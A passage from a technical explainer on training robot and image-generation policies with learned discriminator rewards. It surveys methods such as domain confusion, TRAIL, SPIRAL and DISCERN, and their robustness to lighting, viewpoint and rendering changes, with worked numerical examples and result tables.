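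The changes have to be large enough to cover the gap between the two sets. If the software shifts the brightness of each image by up to 10 levels, the morning images average between 130 and 150 and the evening images between 90 and 110. Brightness still separates them perfectly. With shifts of up to 40 levels, the ranges are 100 to 180 and 60 to 140. Half of each set falls in the overlap, but a brightness threshold still classifies 75% of the images correctly. Subtracting each image's average brightness would remove this cue completely, but the direction of the shadows would remain.

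Żołna and colleagues varied brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, added noise, and sometimes left out one camera. They measured the effect on the block-lifting task, where a policy earns one point for each step it holds the block up, out of 200. The table gives the approximate best score within 12 hours of training. TRAIL, their own method, adds a constraint to the discriminator.

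| Task | Discriminator | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the red block | Standard | 165 | 115 |
| Lift the red block | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift it with two other blocks present | Standard | 30 | 5 |
| Lift it with two other blocks present | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks present, both discriminators needed augmentation, but augmentation alone was not enough for the standard one. Changing the colours or the crop does not move the blue block relative to the red one, so the discriminator could still recognise the arrangements from the demonstrations. Augmentation also cannot produce a view of the side of a mug that the camera never filmed, so a large change of viewpoint needs more photographs or a method that works on the network's features.

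### Domain confusion

*Domain confusion* trains a network to extract features that do not reveal which set-up, or domain, an image came from. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, used it to learn from demonstrations filmed from a different angle. Their discriminator has three parts:

- The feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, $\sigma_t$ for the image at step $t$.
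- The success classifier $R$ takes the features of two images four steps apart and estimates whether they come from an expert.
- The domain classifier $K$ takes the features of one image and estimates whether it comes from the expert's set-up or the robot's.

The combined loss is

$$L = \sum_t \text{CE}\left(R(\sigma_t, \sigma_{t+4}),\, c\right) + \lambda\, \text{CE}\left(K(\sigma_t),\, d\right)$$

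where CE is the cross-entropy, $c$ is the label for expert or non-expert, and $d$ is the label for the set-up. Training adjusts both classifiers to lower their own terms. When the gradient passes from $K$ back into the feature extractor, however, the software reverses its sign, so the extractor changes in the direction that makes $K$ less accurate. If $K$ can tell morning from evening by brightness, the extractor learns to leave brightness out of the features. $K$ may then find another cue, such as the shadows, and the extractor learns to leave that out as well.

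This only works if the two labels differ. If all the morning images show success and all the evening images show failure, $c$ and $d$ are the same label, and removing information about the set-up from the features also removes information about success. Stadie and colleagues therefore recorded both expert and non-expert behaviour in the expert's set-up. For the mug, someone would have to photograph some failures in the morning too.

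The experiments covered three simple simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, and balancing a pendulum. In the first two, the expert and the learner had cameras about 40 degrees apart and targets of different colours. In the reaching task, their arms also had different proportions. The policies learned all three tasks reasonably well, and strong results depended on the domain term in every case. Using two images instead of one helped only slightly.

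Stadie and colleagues also varied the angle between the two cameras and measured the policy's reward after 20 rounds of training. The final reward changed roughly linearly with the angle for the point but more erratically for the arm, so a good result for the arm at one angle is weak evidence about its result at another.

The weight $\lambda$ has to suit the task. If it is too low, the features still reveal the set-up, and if it is too high, training destroys the information that $R$ needs. The method failed on the pendulum task when the researchers moved the camera. They attribute this to the lack of a target in the image, which left the features with too little information. In the reported experiment, they changed only the pendulum's colour.

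Domain confusion can also remove useful information when success is more common in one set-up than in another. Suppose the mug is on the coaster in half of the morning images but only 5% of the evening ones. The mug's position then helps $K$ predict the time of day, so training with the reversed gradient tends to remove that position from the features. Comparing only images that show the same task state would avoid this. *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) matches features between domains in this way, though to transfer a policy rather than to build a reward.

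Later tests of the 2017 method were less favourable. Żołna and colleagues found that it did not adequately prevent irrelevant cues from affecting the discriminator in their robot tasks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, tested it on 14 transfers between simulated bodies. It scored 1.38 on the transfer from a two-legged walker to a running cheetah, and about zero on the other five transfers that involved running or hopping. A change of body is harder to handle than a change of lighting or camera, so these scores understate how well the method handles changes in appearance.

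Kim and colleagues keep the idea of domain confusion but add two safeguards against losing information. A decoder for each domain must reconstruct the original image from the features, which prevents the encoder from discarding the body's position. The features must also stay the same when the other domain's decoder turns them into an image and the encoder processes that image. The method also labels expert frames with numbers that increase from 0.5 to 1 over the demonstration, so the reward rises towards the goal. It scored 4.54 on the transfer from walker to cheetah and did better than four earlier methods on 12 of the 14 transfers.

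### Frames that should carry no information

TRAIL applies a penalty only to images that contain no evidence about the task. At the start of an attempt, neither a human operator nor the policy has achieved anything. If the discriminator can tell their first frames apart, it must be using irrelevant variation. Żołna and colleagues take the first ten frames of each demonstration and each attempt as constraining sets. For a batch of frames $e$ from demonstrations and $a$ from the policy, let $J(e, a)$ be the cross-entropy loss with its sign changed, so that better separation gives a higher value. With $\hat e$ and $\hat a$ for the early frames, the TRAIL discriminator maximises

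$$J(e, a) - \mathbf{1}\left[\text{accuracy on } \hat e, \hat a \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\right] J(\hat e, \hat a)$$

The bracket equals 1 as long as the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly. Otherwise it equals 0, which switches the term off. While it equals 1, training lowers the discriminator's performance on those frames, so the network unlearns the positions of the extra blocks or the colour of the gripper. Without this cutoff, the discriminator could learn to misclassify these frames with confidence, which would also require it to recognise where they came from.

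TRAIL matched the human demonstrations on four simulated tasks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. In another test, the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the one the policy controlled. TRAIL's policy scored higher than the demonstrators, while the standard discriminator did worse than before, even with augmentation.

Some of the improvement comes from ending attempts early. Once a policy begins to succeed, its images resemble those in the demonstrations, and labelling them as negatives pushes the discriminator to rely on irrelevant cues. TRAIL therefore ends an attempt once its score has stayed above the attempt's median for ten consecutive steps. A standard discriminator with this rule still did worse than TRAIL on all four tasks and failed completely at insertion.

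To use the constraint in the mug task, someone would photograph the table in the morning before the robot starts. The penalty can only remove cues that appear in those early frames. If the morning sun casts the mug's shadow across the coaster, for example, the discriminator can still use the shadow, because it appears only once the mug is there.

### Comparing videos of the same task

A robot that works in many rooms will encounter lighting, cameras and furniture that its training images don't include. Chen and colleagues get more varied training data from existing videos of people. Their discriminator takes two videos and estimates whether both show the same task. A positive pair might be a person closing a cupboard and a robot closing a drawer, so appearance helps little and the network has to use what happens to the object.

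The human videos come from Something-Something V2, a collection of 220,837 short clips labelled with 174 basic actions. A video encoder, pretrained on the whole collection and then frozen, summarises each video. A small network is trained with a cross-entropy loss to compare the summaries. Human videos far outnumber robot videos, so each video in a training batch has a 50% chance of being a robot video. The robot plans with a video-prediction model and carries out the actions whose predicted video best matches a human demonstration.

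In simulation, Chen and colleagues changed the scene's colours, then the colours and the viewpoint, and then the colours, the viewpoint and the arrangement of the objects. Training on human and robot videos raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average compared with training on robot videos alone. They then trained a discriminator for a real arm on 80 robot demonstrations of each of two tasks. The demonstrations were filmed with a file cabinet in the scene, and the tests used a toy kitchen instead. The table gives successes out of 20 trials.

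| Videos used to train the discriminator | Close the kitchen door | Push a box left (new task) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 5 | 5 |
| Robot only | 5 | 6 |
| Robot and 2 human tasks | 7 | 7 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 13 | 14 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 9 | 11 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 10 | 9 |

Without human videos, the discriminator was hardly better than random actions in the new scene. The best mixture more than doubled the number of successes. With only 20 trials, though, the differences between using 6, 9 and 12 human tasks may be due to chance.

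This breadth makes the reward less precise. A label such as "pushing something from right to left" applies whether a mug stops on the coaster or on its rim, so the training data doesn't distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues tested only coarse tasks. In simulation, they also trained the video-prediction model on data from the test scene, so those experiments measured how well the reward coped with a new scene, not how well the whole system did.

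### One discriminator per viewpoint

Another option is to score the policy from several viewpoints instead of requiring one score to work from every angle. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Weinberger and colleagues, 2023) does this with discriminators, aiming for a policy that none of them can distinguish from the expert at any viewpoint. The learner chooses the viewpoint for the next demonstration. In the paper's example of a kitchen robot learning to chop vegetables, a side view shows how the knife moves and a front view shows where the fingers go.

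Klein and colleagues describe behaviour by a list of $d$ features, such as positions, and treat each camera $v$ as a matrix $A_v$ that turns those features into what the camera records. They show that matching the expert's average features in every view guarantees the expert's reward if the reward is a weighted sum of the features and the matrices stacked together have rank $d$, meaning that the cameras together lose no information about the features.

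For other rewards, the guarantee fails even if the cameras jointly record everything. Suppose there are two coasters, one near and to the left, the other far and to the right, and the expert puts the mug on each half the time. A policy instead puts it near and to the right half the time, and far and to the left the other half. A front camera that records only left or right captures the same proportions for both, as does a side camera that records only near or far. Neither discriminator can therefore distinguish the policy from the expert, although the policy never puts the mug on a coaster. Klein and colleagues show that the expert's performance can be achieved if each group of features that jointly affects the reward is visible from a single viewpoint. In this example, a camera above the table would meet that condition.

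Separate discriminators need training images from each viewpoint, and the robot needs a camera at each viewpoint during training. This is feasible for a few fixed cameras but not for lighting, which changes continuously.

### Translating simulated images

Policies often train in simulation, where it is easy to run many attempts, while the goal images are real photographs. The discriminator can then tell the simulated images from the photographs by rendering style. One way to prevent this is to translate each simulated image into a realistic one before the discriminator scores it.

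CycleGAN, a common method for translating between simulated and real images, doesn't need matching pairs of them. One generator turns simulated images into realistic ones and another does the reverse, and each has a discriminator that judges whether its output looks genuine. An additional loss compares each image with the result of translating it to the other style and back. Without that loss, a generator could output any genuine-looking image without penalty, even one of a different scene.

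*RL-CycleGAN* (Rao, Harris et al., 2020) explains why even this loss doesn't guarantee that objects stay in place. The first generator can move an object if the second moves it back, or it can delete the object and hide in the image the information needed to restore it. Such errors could give a policy a high reward for failing. If every real photograph shows the mug on the coaster, a translator can make its output look genuine by drawing the mug there whatever the simulator shows. The real photographs used to train the translator should therefore show the mug in many positions.

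Rao and colleagues add a loss based on the Q-function, a network that estimates the future reward for taking a given action in a given image. The estimate has to be similar for the original image, its translation and the version translated back. A grasp that is worthwhile in the simulated image should still be worthwhile after translation, so the loss discourages translations that remove the object.

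Researchers trained policies to grasp objects from a bin using only simulated attempts. Without translating the simulated images to look real, the policy succeeded in 95% of simulated grasps but only 21% of real ones. Randomly varying the simulator's appearance raised the real success rate to 37%, CycleGAN translation raised it to 61%, and CycleGAN with an added Q-function loss raised it to 70%. Both translators were trained on images from 580,000 real grasping attempts. In another experiment, the researchers used only 5,000 real attempts to train both the translator and the policy. That policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 15% for one trained on the real attempts alone.

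These experiments tested policies that acted on translated images, not discriminators that scored them. A discriminator could still detect the small flaws that translation leaves in an image, but translating the goal photographs into the simulator's style and back would give them similar flaws. The simulator records where the mug is, so a researcher can check a sample of translated images to see whether translation has moved it.

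### Removing appearance before training

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino et al., 2025) removes most of the appearance from the images before the discriminator receives them. The method imitates an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of brightness itself. For each pixel, it records +1 if the logarithm of the brightness rose by at least a threshold $C$ between two consecutive frames, −1 if it fell by at least $C$, and 0 otherwise.

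Suppose the edge of the mug moves over a pixel and lowers its brightness from 160 to 100. The logarithm of the brightness changes by $\ln(100/160) = -0.47$. If the light is 20% stronger, the values are 192 and 120 and the change is the same. If instead every pixel is 15 levels brighter, the change is −0.42. With a threshold of 0.2, the pixel records −1 in all three cases. When nothing moves, the result would be blank, so the software shifts one frame by a pixel before comparing them, which preserves outlines. A goal given as a still photograph would have to be represented by those outlines.

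The event method was compared mainly with the method in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024), which uses augmentation to learn features that do not depend on appearance. On simulated movement tasks, with expert videos as the positives, the event method scored 858 and the older method scored 441 when the background differed. When the floor differed, the event method scored 603 and the older method scored 123.

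Ramazzina and colleagues then tested a simulated robot hand, adding the discriminator's score to a sparse reward for completing the task. In the hammer task, the event method scored 174 with different lighting and 177 with different colours, close to the expert's 184, while the older method scored 99 and 118. In the door-opening task, the older method scored higher with different lighting, 150 to 111. The event method scored higher with different colours, 106 to 79, but that gap was smaller than the variation between training runs.

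In simulation, recent methods can perform almost as well as the expert despite large changes in colour and lighting, but not on every task. None of these experiments used a real robot or tested a change of viewing angle. Event images consist largely of outlines, which change when the camera moves, so using them offers no obvious protection against such a change.

### When the task needs the cue

Whether a difference is irrelevant depends on the task. Colour matters if the robot has to pick up the red cube and leave the blue one, and brightness matters if it has to switch on a lamp. Augmentation that changes hues at random trains the discriminator to accept either cube. Event images also fail to distinguish the cubes if they have the same brightness and shape, because their outlines are then identical. Ramazzina and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited when appearance matters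 to the task. In the point task of Stadie and colleagues, the target's colour differed between the two set-ups, so domain confusion would have trained the features to exclude that colour.

Żołna and colleagues' augmentation is a reasonable compromise for coloured blocks. It varies brightness, contrast and saturation but not hue, so red normally stays distinguishable from blue and green. A researcher can also add hard negatives, such as images of the gripper holding the blue cube.

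### A test for invariance

A simple test shows whether the score depends on the mug's position and not on lighting, viewing angle or rendering. The tester leaves the mug on the coaster and changes the light, the camera and the renderer one at a time, recording the raw score $f$ for each image. The tester then keeps those conditions fixed and moves the mug to the coaster's rim. The conditions should include some that the discriminator was not trained on. Suppose the scores are as follows.

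| Condition | Mug on coaster | Mug on rim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning light | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Evening light | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Camera moved by 10 degrees | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Simulated image | 0.4 | −1.5 | 1.9 |

Moving the mug changes the score by about 1.9 in every condition. Changing the light from morning to evening alters it by at most 0.5, so lighting has a relatively small effect on this discriminator's score. Switching from a morning photograph to a simulated image of the same successful outcome lowers the score by 2.7, which is more than moving the mug does. As a result, a morning photograph of a failure scores higher than a simulated image of a success.

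In the simulator, success still scores higher than failure, so a reward that uses the raw score can guide the policy. But a yes-or-no reward that requires $D > 0.85$ (equivalently, $f > 1.73$) would count every success in the simulator or with the moved camera as a failure.

Both halves of the test are necessary, because a discriminator that gave every image the same score would also be unaffected by lighting. The second half should include replacing the red cube with a blue one, which should lower the score. If the discriminator continues to train alongside the policy, the researcher should repeat the test at intervals, because the discriminator can rely more on irrelevant variation as the policy improves.

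## Training the policy on the discriminator's score

A discriminator's score changes smoothly with every pixel, so software can calculate which pixel changes would raise it. Software usually can't calculate which actions would produce those changes. It may show that darker pixels over the coaster would raise the score, but not which push of the gripper would darken them. The effect of a push depends on friction and the mug's weight, and there is no gradient for that effect on a real table. Most simulators and painting programs don't provide gradients for the effects of actions either. The policy then gets only the score, a single number, and has to learn by trial and error which actions raise it.

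### How a policy learns from a number

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust how likely each action is. At every step the policy assigns a probability to each possible action and draws one at random. If the rollout earns more than expected, training makes the actions in it more likely, and if it earns less, training makes them less likely. Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning*, use a version with this loss:

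$$L_\pi = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\left[R_t - V(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $R_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end, and $V(s_t)$ is a learned estimate of that total. The discriminator's score appears only in $R_t$, which training treats as a constant.

Suppose the arm can only push the mug left or right. The probability of pushing left is $1/(1+e^{-h})$, where $h$ is a number that training adjusts. It starts at 0, which makes both pushes equally likely. Pushing left leads to an image that scores 2 and pushing right to one that scores 0, so $V$ is 1. After a push to the left, the bracket is +1 and the gradient of $\log \pi$ with respect to $h$ is 0.5. After a push to the right, the bracket is −1 and the gradient is −0.5. The product of the bracket and the gradient is +0.5 in both cases,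 so both rollouts raise $h$. With a step size of 0.2, one rollout of each kind raises $h$ to 0.2 and the probability of pushing left to 55%.

The whole training loop has four steps:

1. The policy carries out a batch of rollouts, and the software stores the actions and images.
2. The discriminator scores the images, and the scores become rewards.
3. The policy-gradient update changes the policy.
4. The discriminator trains on goal images as positives and stored rollout images as negatives, and the loop starts again.

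A system with a frozen classifier, such as PAKT, leaves out the fourth step. When the discriminator keeps training, the same image can get a different reward an hour later, so a rising average score doesn't prove that the policy is improving.

Collecting rollouts is the slow part of training. A Wasserstein discriminator works better if it trains more often than the policy, so Ganin and colleagues store the final images of recent rollouts, in 20 batches of 64, and the discriminator reuses them instead of waiting for new ones. Researchers can also run the loop in a simulator and transfer the finished policy to the real robot. Meng, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sensor-Space Based Robust Kinematic Control of Redundant Soft Manipulator by Learning* for an air-driven soft arm that has to work in confined spaces. Their discriminator compares the simulated arm's behaviour with demonstrations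 recorded on the real one, though it receives poses and sensor signals instead of images.

### SPIRAL

Ganin and colleagues built SPIRAL, a system that reproduces a picture by giving commands to a graphics program. Its task resembles that of a robot given a goal image, because it can act only through the program and only the resulting picture shows whether it succeeded.

In the painting tasks, each command sets the end point of a brush stroke, a control point that bends it, and the brush's size, pressure and colour. The policy can also move the brush without painting. In the 3D task, each command can place an object on a platform and set its type, position, size and colour, change the last object, or do nothing. The policy sees the picture so far before each command. With 20 commands, there are about $10^{115}$ possible sequences in the 3D task, though many produce the same scene. A general-purpose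 random search failed on 100 test scenes even after thousands of evaluations per scene, whereas the trained policy needed only one attempt at each.

The reward is zero until the last command, when the policy receives the Wasserstein discriminator's score for the finished picture. A Wasserstein score has no natural zero, so Ganin and colleagues train the discriminator to keep its average score near 0. The early-stopping problem doesn't arise because the policy can't shorten an attempt.

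For comparison, a second policy of the same kind was trained with pixel distance as the reward, also given at the end. Both policies were then evaluated by the pixel distance between their pictures and the targets.

| Target images | Policy trained on pixel distance | Policy trained on the discriminator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Learned only with additional rewards | Learned faster and ended with lower pixel distance |
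| Characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot) | Failed | Convincing copies |
| Photographs of celebrities (CelebA) | Beat random strokes, then got stuck | Blurry, with the right layout and colours |
| Simulated 3D scenes of up to five objects | Failed | Nearly perfect copies of new scenes |

On all four sets, the policy trained on the discriminator's score ended with a lower pixel distance than the policy trained to minimise pixel distance.

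The policy also gets little information from a single final reward. In the faces it painted, many strokes from the first half of an attempt ended up completely hidden under later ones. Ganin and colleagues suspect that the policy could not identify which strokes had earned the reward.

### Why the learned score gave better pixel distance

This result looks odd at first, because in theory the discriminator could have learned pixel distance itself. An appendix to the SPIRAL paper works this out for a single target image $g$. Let $f$ be any score whose slope is at most 1, which is the limit that the gradient penalty approximates. Then $f$ can't fall by more than the distance between two images:

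$$f(g) - f(x) \leq \lVert x - g\rVert_2$$

Averaging over the policy's images $x$ shows that no such discriminator can separate the target's score from their average score by more than their average distance from the target. The function $f(x) = -\lVert x-g\rVert_2$ reaches this limit exactly. It scores the target 0 and every other image minus its distance, and its slope is 1. Minus the Euclidean distance is therefore an optimal discriminator. (The appendix prints the distance without the minus sign, but the reward needs it, since otherwise the worst picture would earn the most.)

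Other functions reach the same limit. Suppose the policy always produces the same image $x_g$, at distance $d$ from the target. A discriminator is then optimal if its score falls by $d$ along the straight line from $g$ to $x_g$, and nothing fixes its values elsewhere except the limit on the slope. One such function is a tilted plane:

$$f(x) = -\frac{(x_g - g)\cdot(x - g)}{d}$$

In an example with two-pixel images, the target is (0, 0) and the policy's image is (10, 0). The image (8, 6) is also at distance 10 from the target, so pixel distance scores both images −10. The plane scores the policy's image −10 but (8, 6) −8, so the policy can raise its score by producing (8, 6) instead. Ganin and colleagues argue that this kind of slope can direct the search towards better images when pixel distance scores the candidates equally.

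The argument is weaker than it seems when applied to the mug. Images of the mug at any position that doesn't overlap the target are equally far from the goal image, which is the plateau again. Suppose the policy always leaves the mug at one such position, A. The plane gives the goal a score of 0, the mug at A a score of $-d$, and the mug at any position that overlaps neither A nor the target a score of $-d/2$. The policy therefore gains by moving the mug away from A, but it gains as much by pushing it to the far edge of the table as by pushing it up to the coaster. The plane also scores some images beyond the goal higher than the goal itself, so it is useful only until the policy changes, after which the discriminator has to be trained again.

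A slope that points towards the target has to come from the network and its training. The appendix makes a similar point, that in practice the discriminator only approximates the Wasserstein objective and its training stops well before the optimum. In a small experiment, Ganin and colleagues made images of a solid circle in every possible position, chose one as the target, and trained a network to tell whether two images match. Pixel distance was flat wherever the circles didn't overlap, as in the circle example of Fischer and Ritschel, while the network's output had a much more useful slope towards the target. However, this network was trained on circles in all positions, whereas a discriminator in the training loop is trained only on positions that the policy has reached.

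SPIRAL therefore shows mainly that a learned score can guide trial-and-error learning better than pixel distance. Pixel distance was also the final measure, so the advantage can't have come from ignoring lighting or viewpoint. In the 3D task, the same renderer produced the targets and the policy's pictures, so a perfect match was possible. The digits and characters came from real handwriting, but a brush can draw very similar lines. Only the celebrity photographs differed in kind from anything the policy could produce in 20 strokes, and they were at most a mild test of robustness to such differences.

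The experiments also needed far more attempts than a robot can make. To tune its settings, SPIRAL trained 12 copies of the system at once, each with 64 processes producing pictures.

### Rewarding every step

With the reward only at the end, training broke down in longer attempts. Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*, found that policies then learned to do something useful only in the last 15 to 60 steps, however long the attempt was. Their version, SPIRAL++, scores the picture after every command and pays the change:

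$$r_t = D(x_t) - D(x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the discriminator scores four successive images of the mug −3, −2, −2.5 and 0.5. The rewards are the differences between successive scores: 1, −0.5 and 3. They add up to 3.5, the last score minus the first, because the scores in between cancel. If the discount factor is 1 and all attempts start from the same image, the total reward therefore ranks attempts exactly as the final score would, but each action gets immediate feedback. With this change to the reward, policies made use of attempts of up to 1,000 steps.

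Score differences also remove the incentive to hold the mug just short of the coaster, because standing still earns nothing. Moving forwards and then back also earns nothing if the discount factor is 1. At 0.99, the policy keeps 1% of the forward move's gain on each round trip, and at 0.9 it keeps 10%. Multiplying the later score in each difference by the discount factor would make the cancellation exact, but Mellor and colleagues don't do this.

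In the painting experiments, discount factors from 0 to 0.99 gave the best results. At 0, the policy is trained to maximize only the reward from the next stroke. It could still paint good pictures from a blank canvas, which suggests that the score tends to rise with each stroke. A robot arm can't rely on such steady increases. If the gripper is on the wrong side of the mug, it has to go around before it can push, and the score may not rise until it pushes. The discount factor then has to be high enough for that later gain to reward the earlier movements.

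SPIRAL++ also replaced the Wasserstein loss with the standard cross-entropy loss and used spectral normalisation to limit the discriminator's steepness. Its discriminators always separated the paintings from photographs with high confidence, but their scores still ranked the paintings well enough to train the policy. A discriminator that always distinguishes rollouts from the goal can therefore still be a useful reward if something keeps its scores from becoming nearly identical for all rollouts. Mellor and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for better pictures is mostly visual.

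They add that some other painting agents learn very fast by backpropagating through a learned model of the painting program, but the model has to be accurate.

### Goals that the policy cannot match exactly

SPIRAL paired the target with itself for positive examples and with the policy's painting for negatives, so its discriminator could take the shortcut of checking whether the two images were identical. Mellor and colleagues prevent this by showing the discriminator one half of the target, together with the other half of either the target or the painting. The discriminator has to judge whether the halves belong together. This suits faces, since much of one side of a face can be inferred from the other. If a mug could belong anywhere on a bare table, the half of the image without the mug would give little information about where it should be in the other half.

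*Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) trains a different kind of discriminator for goals that include things the policy can't control. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a goal image shows a submarine among fish. The policy can steer the submarine but not the fish, so it can rarely reproduce the whole image.

Their method, DISCERN, gives the policy a goal image $g$ from its own past experience. After a fixed number of steps, the discriminator receives the final image $x_T$ and has to pick out $g$ from a set that also contains four decoys, $d_1$ to $d_4$. A network $e$ turns each image into a list of 32 numbers, scaled to length 1, so that the product $e(x)\cdot e(g)$ measures how similar two images are. The probability that the discriminator gives to the right goal is

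$$q = \frac{\exp\left(5\,e(x_T)\cdot e(g)\right)}{\exp\left(5\,e(x_T)\cdot e(g)\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\exp\left(5\,e(x_T)\cdot e(d_k)\right)}$$

If the final image has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.1 to each decoy, $q$ is 0.93. Training raises $\log q$. The policy's reward is the similarity to the goal, or 0 if that similarity is negative.

The submarine's final position helps the discriminator identify the goal because the policy steers the submarine based on that goal. The fish move independently of the goal, so their positions carry almost no information about it, and encoding them in the network's 32 numbers would barely help. The policy and this discriminator both do better when the final image reveals which goal the policy was trying to reach, whereas a policy and an ordinary discriminator have opposing objectives.

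Warde-Farley and colleagues used the same policy network to compare this reward with three others: pixel distance, distance between an autoencoder's codes, and a Wasserstein discriminator trained as in SPIRAL. In the games Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, an attempt lasted 50 steps and succeeded if the submarine or character ended within 10% of the playable area from its position in the goal image, both horizontally and vertically. DISCERN reached a large share of the goals in both games, and none of the other rewards produced a policy that reached them reliably.

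The Wasserstein discriminator failed, although the same design had worked in SPIRAL. Warde-Farley and colleagues suspect that all three alternatives depended too much on visual similarity. The identical pairs probably made this worse. A perfect copy was possible in SPIRAL's 3D scenes, but in Seaquest the fish alone make almost every final image differ from the goal. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because DISCERN's reward used image features from the policy network, while the Wasserstein discriminator had to learn its own from pixels.

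DISCERN also relies on *hindsight*. In a quarter of the training examples, the software replaces the goal with an image from the last three steps of the attempt and gives the policy a reward of 1, as if that had been the goal all along. Two further tests show that this and the learned reward are both necessary:

| Training method | Goals reached in Seaquest | Goals reached in Montezuma's Revenge |
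|---|---|---|
| Hindsight only, no learned reward | 12% | 11.4% |
| Learned reward only, no hindsight | 11.4% | 8% |

The results with hindsight alone were about as good as acting at random.

DISCERN did better than the other rewards on several simulated control tasks but not all, in tests with 100 goal images and 20 trials for each. When the task was to move a cart with a hinged pole, the policy learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. The policy trained with the autoencoder reward matched both when the pole hung down. No method had any real success with a simulated arm that handles objects.

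DISCERN rewards the policy for controlling anything well enough that the discriminator can identify its goal. Early in training, a robot controls its arm much better than it controls the mug, so the discriminator could identify most goals from the arm's pose alone, and the policy would gain little extra reward by learning to push the mug. Pixel error has the same weakness. Choosing decoys that show the arm in the same pose as the goal, but the mug elsewhere, should help.

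### Learning values without a separate reward

All these methods first learn a reward and then estimate how much reward each action will bring. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) combined the two steps. Its classifier $C(s,a)$ takes a state and an action and estimates whether success will follow at some later point. The policy chooses actions that raise $C$.

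The classifier needs training labels for situations in which the task is still unfinished, and it gets them from its own estimate one step later. Let $\rho = C/(1-C)$, and let $\rho'$ be the same ratio for the next situation and action. The user's success examples get the label 1. Every other step gets the label

$$y = \frac{\gamma\rho'}{1+\gamma\rho'}$$

If $C$ is 0.2 at the next step, $\rho'$ is 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the label is 0.198, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.2475, or 99% of the next one. The estimate thus spreads backwards from the success examples and shrinks by 1% per step. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier satisfies

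$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success}\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\rho']$$

This is the standard equation for the value of an action, with the probability of success in place of the reward. The examples supply that probability indirectly, so nobody has to calculate it.

An image far from the goal can thus get a useful value even if it looks nothing like success, if the policy has gone on from there to situations that do. This addresses the plateau differently from smoothing the discriminator. The policy still has to explore, because if it never moves the mug, there is no chain of steps from which to estimate that value.

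Eysenbach and colleagues gave each method 200 examples of success for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks, with measured positions as input. Their method did better than every alternative, including the Discriminator-Actor-Critic method of Kostrikov and colleagues, on all seven tasks. It was the only method to make progress on picking objects out of a bin and hammering a nail.

They also tried three simpler tasks with camera images. In one, the robot had to reach an object whose size changed between attempts, so it could not reproduce any of the example images exactly. The new method learned this task faster than the others, and it alone made progress on clearing an object off a table. But all the methods had difficulty with harder image tasks, such as versions of the seven manipulation tasks that used images, so the large gains on those seven don't yet carry over to a robot that has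 only a camera.

Success examples alone also can't determine how likely each situation is to count as success. That depends on how often the user visited it:

$$p(\text{success}\mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid \text{success})}{p_U(s)}\;p_U(\text{success})$$

where $p_U$ describes the situations that the user encountered. Suppose someone tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level while the robot mostly works near the floor. If the method takes the robot's own experience as an estimate of $p_U(s)$, the high shelf looks like a better outcome than the low one, although both are tidy. Other classifiers trained on success examples make the same assumption, usually without stating it. A difference in lighting between the example images and the robot's images would mislead this classifier too. It would also be harder to notice, because there is no separate reward to check before the policy trains.

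### Replacing a hand-weighted sum of errors

Sometimes the errors can be measured, but there are many of them. A simulated humanoid that copies a recorded movement has to match the position, rotation and speed of every joint. The usual reward converts each kind of error into a term between 0 and 1 and adds the terms using hand-chosen weights. Too much weight on one term makes the other errors worse, and a new robot may need new weights.

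*Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a discriminator. Its input is the list of differences $\Delta$ between the recorded movement and the robot's. The only positive example is a list of zeros, which means perfect tracking, and every list from the policy's rollouts is a negative. The reward is $-\log(1-D(\Delta))$. As the policy reduces one kind of error, the discriminator relies more on the others, so the weighting adjusts automatically during training.

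When the only positive example is a list of zeros, a discriminator could return 1 for that list and 0 for everything else, so its score would be flat everywhere except at that one point. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a gradient penalty that pushes the discriminator's slope towards 0 at the negative examples. Tracking errors were much higher without any penalty. The usual Wasserstein penalty, which has a target slope of 1, didn't help enough, and penalising the slope only at the positive example also worked less well.

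They compared the method with DeepMimic, a widely used hand-weighted reward. The table gives the average position error in metres for some of the 15 movements and collections of movements.

| Movement | DeepMimic | Adversarial Differential Discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Run | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| Cartwheel | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| Backflip | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Vault over obstacles | 0.223 | 0.030 |
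| Roll | 0.115 | 0.152 |
| Sideflip | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| More than an hour of mixed movements | 0.029 | 0.028 |

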